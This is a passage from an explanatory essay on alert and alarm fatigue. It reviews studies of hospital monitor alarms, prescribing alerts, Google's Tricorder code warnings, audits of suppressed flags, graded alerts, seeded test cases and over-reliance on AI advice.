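Better equipment can prevent alarms caused by failed wires without removing any warnings about the patient's heart. In a cluster-randomised trial that Paine and colleagues reviewed, disposable heart-monitor wires produced 29% fewer alarms about lost signals than reusable ones, with no reported harm.

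### Short delays

Many alarms stop before anyone could act on them. In the Dutch newborn study, the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds. Staff never hear such an alarm if the monitor waits 15 seconds and sounds only if the reading is still outside the limit. In the Dartmouth-Hitchcock recordings, lowering the limit from 88% to 80% would reduce 1,000 alarms to about 120. Adding a 15-second delay would remove 71% of those, leaving about 35.

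The delay also makes every real alarm 15 seconds late. This hardly matters on a ward where nurses take ten minutes to come, but it could matter when a patient's oxygen falls suddenly and severely. Paine and colleagues report that a 15-second delay, applied afterwards to the data from the recovery-room trial, would have cut alarms about as much as the lower limit did, but could have delayed the detection of such falls. A simple delay can also miss a problem that comes and goes, such as oxygen that dips for ten seconds every minute.

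In *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) combined tiered delays with conditional triggers, which make an alarm depend on further conditions. The median number of alarms per patient-day fell by 75% in a children's intensive care unit and by 82% in a cardiac unit, and the reduction lasted for two years. Emergency calls and urgent transfers did not increase. But each measurement period lasted only four weeks and covered about 2,000 patient-days, so the study could have missed a modest rise in these rare events.

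### Repeats and alerts nobody acts on

Some alarms duplicate others. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a 20-bed intensive care unit that changed 17 monitor settings. The unit switched off the alarm for atrial fibrillation, for instance, because the alarm for an irregular heart rate already covered it. It also disabled several warnings about extra heartbeats and tightened the limit on the number of extra beats per minute to compensate.

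After a unit switched off eight types of alarm and made other changes, alarms fell from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient-day. The eight types accounted for about 27 of the 29 alarms eliminated per patient-day. The other changes had little net effect, and arterial blood pressure alone still set off about 34 alarms per patient-day.

Prescribing software can also hide an alert that a doctor has already dismissed for the same patient. But a doctor may rightly dismiss a warning about a drug on Monday, and by Friday the patient's kidneys may be failing. The software should therefore show the alert again when relevant information changes. Hiding every repeat could lose alerts that doctors would accept. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder once still accepted about 12% of its repeats.

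Many hospitals give decisions about alarms to a committee. PSNet, a patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a hospital where an alarm management committee, teamwork and staff education led to 43% fewer critical alarms. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the committee from that of the education.

A high override rate can identify alerts to consider removing, but the committee still has to find out why people override them, because deleting a malfunctioning alert might remove a useful warning that only needed repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a health system assessed about 1,500 different alerts in the first half of 2023. Analysts looked for unusual patterns in the data, and an expert panel discussed them. Focus groups then examined one alert that had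 begun to malfunction and traced the fault to a change in practice across the organisation and to problems of design and culture.

Committees may also hesitate to remove alerts. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, note that hospitals often find removals difficult to justify because of safety concerns or pressure from patient safety groups. Like the people who set thresholds, committee members are more likely to be blamed for a miss than for wasted time.

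### Severity ranking and acceptance

Software can rank alerts so that alerts about dangerous problems interrupt the reviewer and minor ones appear quietly or lower in a list. This keeps every alert, but a busy reviewer may never reach the bottom of the list and can miss a serious problem that the software ranked too low.

Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles on how the design of prescribing alerts affects acceptance. They compared designs using 22 studies that had checked patients' charts for a change to the prescription. Prescribers accepted about 39% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them, and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. The 62% figure comes from only seven studies, and in four of these the software alerted a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only alternative that appeared to increase acceptance.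 Ranking alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for an override did not appear to increase it.

This is weak evidence against ranking. The review excluded studies that changed a whole alert system if they reported acceptance for only the most urgent alerts, which ranking should help most. The designs also overlapped, since one pop-up could have both a risk level and a shortcut.

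The result for pharmacists is promising, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that more patients benefit. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, 40 of which call for a change, and a doctor who sees them all makes those 40 changes. If a pharmacist screens the alerts first and passes on 50, including 35 of the 40 that call for a change, the doctor may accept all 35. Acceptance rises from 40% to 70%, but five fewer patients get a better prescription. The doctor also saves time by reviewing half as many alerts, which may make the loss worthwhile, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure either effect.

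Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers count acceptance. In three studies that used both methods, rates were about twice as high when researchers searched the chart as when they counted clicks inside the alert. A hospital that changed its alerts and its counting method together could mistake the effect of the new counting method for an improvement in the alerts.

### Fewer alarms and better responses

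Alarms per patient-day fell by a third in the intensive care unit that Sowan and colleagues studied, but the nurses' attitudes hardly changed. Of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after, no more than six changed their view on any question. Almost all agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced trust. The lack of change in attitudes is not surprising, since each patient still set off an alarm about every 24 minutes, compared with every 16 before.

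The much larger cuts that Yang and colleagues made in the two children's units were better received. Nurses there reported that they could respond to alarms better and that fewer alarms seemed nonactionable. The researchers did not time responses, so these reports are evidence only of how the change felt to the nurses.

In a simulator study, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to a monitor with 18 alarms or to one that omitted seven of the nonessential ones. Participants addressed 68.9% of alarms on the first monitor and 86.7% on the second.

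The response rate could have risen just because the second monitor gave fewer useless alarms to skip. Both monitors gave the same eight actionable alarms, and participants with the first monitor addressed about 12 of 18 alarms on average, so they could have addressed all eight and skipped only useless ones. The fall in mistakes is stronger evidence of improvement. Participants incorrectly handled 9.5% of the alarms they addressed with the first monitor and 2.6% with the second.

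The most relevant hospital result comes from a project by Bonafide's team. AHRQ (2024) reports that the project reduced alarm notifications, that fewer nurses reported having to delay their responses, and that staff responded faster to simulated critical alarms. Simulated alarms are a good test because the researchers know that each one calls for a response. The project made several changes, though, so fewer notifications may not be the only reason for the improvement. *Protocol for a new method to measure physiologic monitor alarm responsiveness* (Luo, McLoone and colleagues, 2020) could help other hospitals measure their own staff's responses.

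Responses can also improve for reasons unrelated to the number of alarms. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* describes an intensive care study in which nurses responded about 15% to 23% faster when they had a tool that reminded them of their training, while the comparison group did not improve. If a hospital retrains its nurses and removes alarms at the same time, it can't tell which change made them faster.

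### Google's rule for code warnings

Google has gone further than these hospitals and made developers' opinions of its alerts part of an operating rule. The alerts come from static analysis tools, which look for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to make one such tool, FindBugs, part of engineers' normal work. The first was a dashboard of warnings, which engineers made little use of. In the second, a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. The third displayed warnings during code review, when a colleague checks each proposed change. It ended in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool after too many unhelpful warnings.

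Google's later system, Tricorder, also displays warnings during code review. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, define an "effective false positive" as any warning that a developer chooses not to act on, even if it is technically correct. This is close to the idea of a nonactionable alert. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, ask the code's author to fix the problem, or apply a suggested fix. For each analyzer, the program that produces one kind of warning, Google calculates:

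not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks ÷ ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks)

In 2015, a rate of 10% or more put an analyzer on probation, and its author had to show progress in fixing it. Google could switch the analyzer off immediately if the rate was above 25%. The rule seems to have become stricter by 2018, when the Tricorder team disabled analyzers above 10% until their authors improved them. The team rarely had to disable one permanently.

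Google also removed severity ratings, tried to show only important warnings, and stopped letting developers hide results they disliked. Objective-C programmers had hidden every style warning because a checker meant for C++ was examining their files by mistake. Once they could no longer hide the warnings, they reported the fault and Google fixed it.

The not-useful rate for the whole system was usually about 5% in late 2014, but warnings that developers read and ignored don't affect this rate, so it doesn't show that they acted on the other 95%. If developers saw 100 warnings, asked for 19 fixes, clicked "Not useful" once and ignored 80, the rate would be 5%, although as many as 81 warnings would be effective false positives by Google's definition. The number could be lower because developers often fix problems without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and treat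 the clicks mainly as a sign of annoyance.

A rule based on developers' opinions can also count correct warnings against an analyzer. About once a week, someone reported that one Google check was wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped after Google reworded the message. Google might have withdrawn the check if it had relied on the clicks alone.

When more than about 30% of the reports from Coverity, a commercial analysis tool, were false, customers began to ignore the tool and to dismiss real bugs as false, especially bugs they didn't understand. Each mistaken dismissal made the tool seem less accurate and the next dismissal more likely. Coverity's developers dropped some checks because the reports would have been too hard to understand, so the tool missed bugs it could have found. Guo and Engler quote a programmer who skipped some Coverity reports that looked like false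 positives or seemed too hard to diagnose.

Even a good tool's reports can get worse with use. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, points out that developers fix the real defects but leave the code that triggers false warnings unchanged. If a tool gives 100 warnings and 80 are real, a second run after the repairs gives only the 20 false ones. Google's Tricorder mostly avoids this by showing warnings only on lines a developer has just changed. This can hide a problem that a change causes elsewhere, so Google makes exceptions for some checks, such as one for variables that are no longer used.

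Far more people used Tricorder than FindBugs. In 2014 more than 18,000 people asked for a fix to at least one of Tricorder's style warnings, while 35 ran FindBugs from the command line. Convenience and social pressure partly explain this difference, since Tricorder's warnings appear where colleagues can see them and reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with them. Google's 10% limit also suits work where a missed problem often does little harm. The company can usually fix a bug easily after release, whereas a hospital ward that applied the same limit might have to switch off nearly all its alarms.

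### Screening alerts before a person sees them

An organisation can add a second program that assesses each alert before a reviewer sees it, without changing the software that raises the alerts. The bank that automatically closed its lowest-scoring money-laundering alerts used this approach, and Anthropic's auto mode uses it to decide which of an agent's actions to block.

In the earlier example, software produced 2,088 flags from 100,000 cases, and 90 of the flags were true. Suppose a second program suppresses 80% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. Later the problem cases change, perhaps because criminals adopt a new method, and the program keeps only 60% of the true flags.

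| | No screening | Screening keeps 90% of true flags | Screening keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags the reviewer sees** | 2,088 | 481 | 454 |
| **True flags among them** | 90 | 81 | 54 |
| **Precision** | 4.3% | 17% | 12% |
| **True flags suppressed** | 0 | 9 | 36 |

In both cases, the reviewer has a much better queue than before. When the screening gets worse, the reviewer sees slightly fewer flags and a lower share of true ones, which could equally mean the problem has become rarer. The reviewer can't tell that the number of suppressed true flags has risen from 9 to 36.

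Retraining the program on the reviewer's decisions would not correct this, because the reviewer never judges the suppressed flags. The program may keep learning to recognise the cases it already catches.

It can also be hard to define what the program should suppress. van de Ruit (2025), in a master's thesis on a children's intensive care unit in Rotterdam, judged machine-learning screening unsuitable for clinical use. One difficulty is that an alarm that needs no action can still be an early warning. A program trained only on whether staff acted might remove alarms that prompt a nurse to watch a patient more closely.

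### Auditing suppressed alerts

An organisation can find the screening program's misses by properly investigating a random sample of the flags it suppresses. In the example, the program suppresses about 1,600 flags. A sample of 300 would contain about two true flags when the program works well and about seven after it gets worse. At ten minutes a check, the audit takes 50 hours. Checking the 481 flags that get through takes another 80, for a total of 130 hours, compared with 348 hours to check every flag.

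A small audit can detect a large failure but can't precisely estimate how often a rare one occurs. If auditors find two true flags among 300, the best estimate is that the program suppressed a total of about 11, but the true number could plausibly be from two to about 35. When the program is working well, a sample of only 100 would more often than not contain no true flags, and someone might wrongly take that as proof that the program misses nothing. Repeating the audit every month would build a larger sample and could reveal changes over time.

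Auditors who know that the program rejected a flag may be too ready to agree. The organisation could reduce this bias by mixing the sampled flags with ordinary ones without marking them. But reviewers who already dismiss most flags unread would dismiss the sampled ones too, so the audit needs people with enough time to investigate. Auditors could also take more of the sample from flags that the program only narrowly rejected, where mistakes are probably more common, as long as they allow for this when they estimate the total number of mistakes.

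Checking only the cases that later led to visible harm takes less work. The children's hospital unit did something similar when it examined emergencies after changing its limits. This method would work less well for a bank, where missed cases often stay hidden, so a bank needs a random sample more.

Auditing suppressed alerts still doesn't reveal the cases that the original software failed to flag. In the example, there are ten of these among 97,912 unflagged cases, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including any of them.

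## Remedies that help reviewers judge individual flags

An organisation can also keep the same flags and change what reviewers know about each one, or what they can do about it. Unlike a higher threshold or a screening program, this doesn't hide any true flags. But reviewers who find the flags more convincing may also accept more false ones, so a good test has to count both the false flags they accept and the true flags they reject.

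### Alerts that state how likely a problem is

A graded alert gives the reviewer some idea of how likely it is to be true. The simplest version adds a second threshold, so strong cases set off a red alarm and weaker ones a yellow warning. The number of alerts stays the same, but the reviewer no longer has to treat them all alike.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in the simulated chemical plant with 44 students who could not check the alerts. Each student got 68 alerts for 100 containers, and about 29 of the alerts were true. One group saw identical alarms, and the other two saw the same alerts sorted into two or three grades.

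| Group | Type of alert | Alerts | Share true | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ungraded** | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| **Two grades** | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| **Three grades** | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer unnecessary repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. The averages show why. If students chose at random within each grade, they would have made about 22 unnecessary repairs with ungraded alarms, 11 with two grades and 9 with three. The number of faulty containers they repaired would have risen only from 16 to 17 with two grades and 20 with three. Grading shifted the cry-wolf effect to the warnings, which are more often false, but with two grades the warnings still included about 15 of the 29 true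 alerts.

Students whose system used three grades ignored nearly all the weaker warnings, as if someone had raised the threshold. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk suggest this might explain the benefit of the extra grade. If so, an organisation could get much of the same benefit by raising the threshold, but its reviewers could no longer look at weak alerts when they had time.

Grades are more clearly useful when people can check alerts, because they show which ones most need checking. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants who could check alerts checked 92% of ungraded alarms. With graded alerts, they checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and got more of their other work done.

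However, in the cockpit experiment described earlier, Wickens and Colcombe found that three levels of alert worked no better than two. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a fair test, because the levels indicated how far apart the aircraft would be, not how likely the alert was to be true. Even when an alert predicts that aircraft will pass dangerously close, it may be more likely false than true.

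Software can also give a probability instead of a colour. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the alerts marked "30%" turn out to be true. Calibration depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem. Evidence that makes an alert 25% likely to be true when 1 case in 1,000 has the problem makes it only about 3% likely when 1 case in 10,000 does. A vendor's probabilities may therefore be far too high for a customer with a lower base rate.

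Reviewers also need to know what to do with the number. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes that security software show a calibrated probability together with a recommendation based on a version of the expected-value rule. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), so the analyst should investigate any alert that is at least 9% likely to be true. Without such advice, many people would probably dismiss a "9%" alert. In simulations, the proposed display greatly reduced losses compared with one showing uncalibrated scores. However, no analysts took part, and much of the benefit comes from Chowdhury and Tanvir's assumption that analysts would follow the 9% recommendation but, with uncalibrated scores, would investigate only alerts scored at 70% or more.

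### Evidence and explanations

Evidence shown beside a flag can help reviewers check it faster. In the chemical-plant experiments, most people who could look at the container did so even when few alarms were true. But some information shown with a flag only restates the software's output in more detail.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and the verdict of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The researchers randomly chose who also saw separate AI verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details, and who saw written explanations.

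| Information added | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate verdicts** | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| **Explanations** | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Explanations led people to follow more correct advice. They also rejected slightly less wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions because most of the advice was correct, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. Even participants who saw both separate verdicts and explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every verdict.

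The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when both verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, but participants had no way to know this. Outside the experiment, agreement between independent sources is often good evidence. These verdicts came from the same language model, though, which can make the same mistake in both.

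*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, found that agreement between the systems can help or mislead teams. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When only one system was right, teams switched 45% of the time. When both gave the same wrong answer, this led teams to abandon a correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

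Software can give a persuasive explanation for its own mistake. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it more. They also cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim themselves. A security analyst can't verify an explanation such as "unusual behaviour", but can check "This account logged in from a new country at 3 a.m." by asking the employee whether they were travelling.

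### Reports of how past flags turned out

Reviewers who stop checking flags also stop learning how accurate the flags are. An organisation can audit dismissed flags and tell reviewers what it finds. It should report the results separately for different kinds of flag. In the earlier worked example, precision was 4.3% overall but 25% for the strongest flags, so reviewers who saw only the overall figure could end up ignoring flags that were worth checking.

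Reviewers may give good flags too little weight even when they get immediate feedback on every decision. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for a digit in blurred images, and told them after every answer whether they were right. In 200 of the 280 trials, a red or green cue indicated whether the digit was probably there. The students would have done better by following the cue and ignoring the image. In the last block of trials, those with the more accurate cues reached a d′ of 2.39, compared with 3.03 for the cue alone. For those with less accurate cues, the figures were 1.46 and 1.93. Every student got feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helped.

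Feedback can even turn people against a system that is better than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier experiments, in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. A monthly list of false flags could have the same effect. A fairer report would also include how many problem cases reviewers would have missed without the flags.

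### Letting reviewers adjust the system

People may be more willing to use imperfect software if they can correct it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

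In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32% chose the model if they could not change its forecasts. If they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and if they could change half of the forecasts by any amount, 73% did. A second experiment, with 816 participants, tested how much control people needed. When participants could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. When the limit was 2 percentiles, too small to correct most of the model's errors, 68% still chose it.

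Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts and earned more, mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, people who had adjusted forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again, even after learning how well they had done.

Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasts rather than flags. Reviewers can usually reject any flag already, but they lack control over which flags they receive. A comparable remedy might therefore let a nurse change an alarm limit within a safe range, or let an analyst switch off a rule for a week. The study did not test whether such control would make people check flags more carefully. Its participants also benefited from using the model because it was better than their own judgement, which may not be true of software whose flags are mostly false.

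Letting reviewers adjust a flagging system also has risks. Developers at Google hid every warning from a faulty checker, and nobody reported the fault until Google removed the option to do so. An organisation that gives reviewers this control should therefore record their changes and check some of the flags they no longer see.

### Seeded test cases

Airport security officers, called screeners, inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags but very rarely see a real bomb or gun. To keep them looking, many airports have long used threat image projection, which inserts a recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they spot something suspicious. As Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, the screener then sees a message saying whether it was a test image.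 Another message appears if the screener misses a test image.

An organisation could insert test cases into a queue of flags in the same way, although screeners search every bag rather than respond to flags. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 flags, only one of which is true, and the organisation adds 30 realistic test flags that it knows should be accepted.

| | No test flags | Realistic test flags | Test flags the reviewer recognises |
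|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags in the queue** | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| **Flags that should be accepted** | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| **Share worth accepting among flags that could be real** | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.1% |

The test flags raise the apparent base rate. If the reviewer's cut-off for checking is 2%, ignoring the original queue is rational. With 30 test flags, checking becomes worthwhile if missing a test is as unpleasant for the reviewer as missing a real case. Airports can make missing a test unpleasant, because European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low. The higher rate may also help reviewers notice real cases, because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see.

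Test flags also measure a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who finds 24 of the 30 has a rate of 80%, which could hardly be estimated from the one true flag. The reviewer also gets immediate feedback on all 30, which is especially valuable in work such as computer security, where the result of a real mistake may not appear for months.

The evidence from airports is fairly good. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 test images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags and were shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher scores also found more of the real items. But the test images were easier to spot than the real items, so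 a screener who finds 90% of them probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

An individual's score is also imprecise unless it covers many tests. Buser and colleagues calculate that an airport needs about 125 test images per screener for a rough comparison, and about 214 before a score should have consequences such as compulsory training. If 2.9% of bags carry a test image, a screener has to check roughly 7,400 bags to see 214 test images. At the same rate, a reviewer who sees 50 flags a day would need about seven months to complete that many tests.

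The score is unreliable if reviewers can recognise the test flags. As the last column of the table shows, a reviewer who recognises all 30 can accept them and ignore everything else, scoring 100% but missing the true flag. Partial recognition also inflates the score. A reviewer who recognises ten tests and finds 70% of the other 20 scores 80%.

Airports have this problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They said this of 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners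 had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images.

The feedback can also mislead. When a screener reports a suspicious object and the system indicates that it was not a test image, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, even though the object could be a real threat.

### Training and staffing

Training can teach reviewers which flags matter, how to check them and how to prevent false ones. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues observed an intensive care unit in Iran for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a six-session workshop for its 60 nurses (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 2021). The share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

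The nurses may not have become better at responding, because the mix of alarms also changed. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, while true ones rose from 142 to 267. If nurses had responded effectively to 60% of true alarms and 34% of false ones both before and after the workshop, the change in mix alone would have produced the entire rise. The researchers did not report responses to true and false alarms separately, so the published figures don't show whether or how nurses' handling of true alarms changed.

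The drop in false alarms is a good result in itself, and the workshop may have contributed to it. Nurses learned to prepare patients' skin for electrodes and adjust alarm limits, and they then began to set limits for individual patients, which they had not done during the first 100 hours. The near doubling of true alarms is harder to explain by training. The unit may have had sicker patients in the second period, or the observers may have classified alarms differently. Comparing the unit with a similar one that had no workshop would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers also began the second round of observations only two weeks after the training, which is too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

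There is even less direct evidence about staffing. In the second Philadelphia study, nurses with one patient answered alarms in about a third of the time other nurses took. But a hospital may give a nurse only one patient because that patient is very ill, which could also explain the faster response. The laboratory finding that extra tasks led people to ignore low-precision alarms is better evidence that time matters. At the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. This may help them stay attentive, but the researchers did not compare it with longer periods.

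Hiring more staff would give reviewers time to check flags properly, but it would not make the flags more accurate. In the worked example, 96 of every 100 flags would still be false. Hiring may therefore work best together with a remedy that makes each check shorter or more likely to find a real problem.

### The risk of accepting too much

The main objection to these remedies is that they could replace distrust with automation bias, which is a real risk. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict followed 67.8% of its correct advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. Those who also saw separate verdicts and explanations followed 77.4% of the correct advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. If reviewers treated flags the same way, adding this information could help or do harm, depending on the system's precision (the share of its flags that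 are correct).

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions if 750 flags are true** | 618 | 669 |
| **Correct decisions if 250 flags are true** | 498 | 459 |

The second row is only an illustration, because real reviewers would probably accept fewer flags if they knew that most were false. It also gives all errors equal weight. With 250 true flags, the added information leads reviewers to accept 24 more true flags and 63 more false ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a false flag wastes ten minutes and missing a true one results in a death, but not if each accepted flag leads to an accusation against a student.

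Researchers increasingly measure two kinds of error separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes over-reliance, when people accept wrong advice, from under-reliance, when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. A reviewer can report more trust in a system without getting better at this.

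More trust can make reviewers worse at judging individual flags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. People corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI, or when making corrections took extra effort. Reviewers may therefore accept more false flags if their organisation campaigns to build confidence in its software or makes them justify every override in writing. One alternative is to make reviewers think before they can accept the software's advice. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

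Under-reliance can be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, more than twice the rate at which they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice.

Some groups may also be better than others at judging advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified military targets, then reconsidered after getting advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were better than members of the public who had done the same task at judging when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and experience with AI may have helped, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training.

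An organisation could find out which problem it has by planting some test flags that reviewers should accept and some they should reject. Most airport scores count only the threats that screeners find, so a screener who called every bag suspicious would score 100%. Buser and colleagues point out that systems which show recorded images of whole bags can include harmless bags, and so can measure false alarms too. Suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of true test flags and 80% of false ones, while another accepts 85% and 20%. The first finds slightly more true cases and might express more confidence in the software, but the second is much better at telling true flags from false ones.
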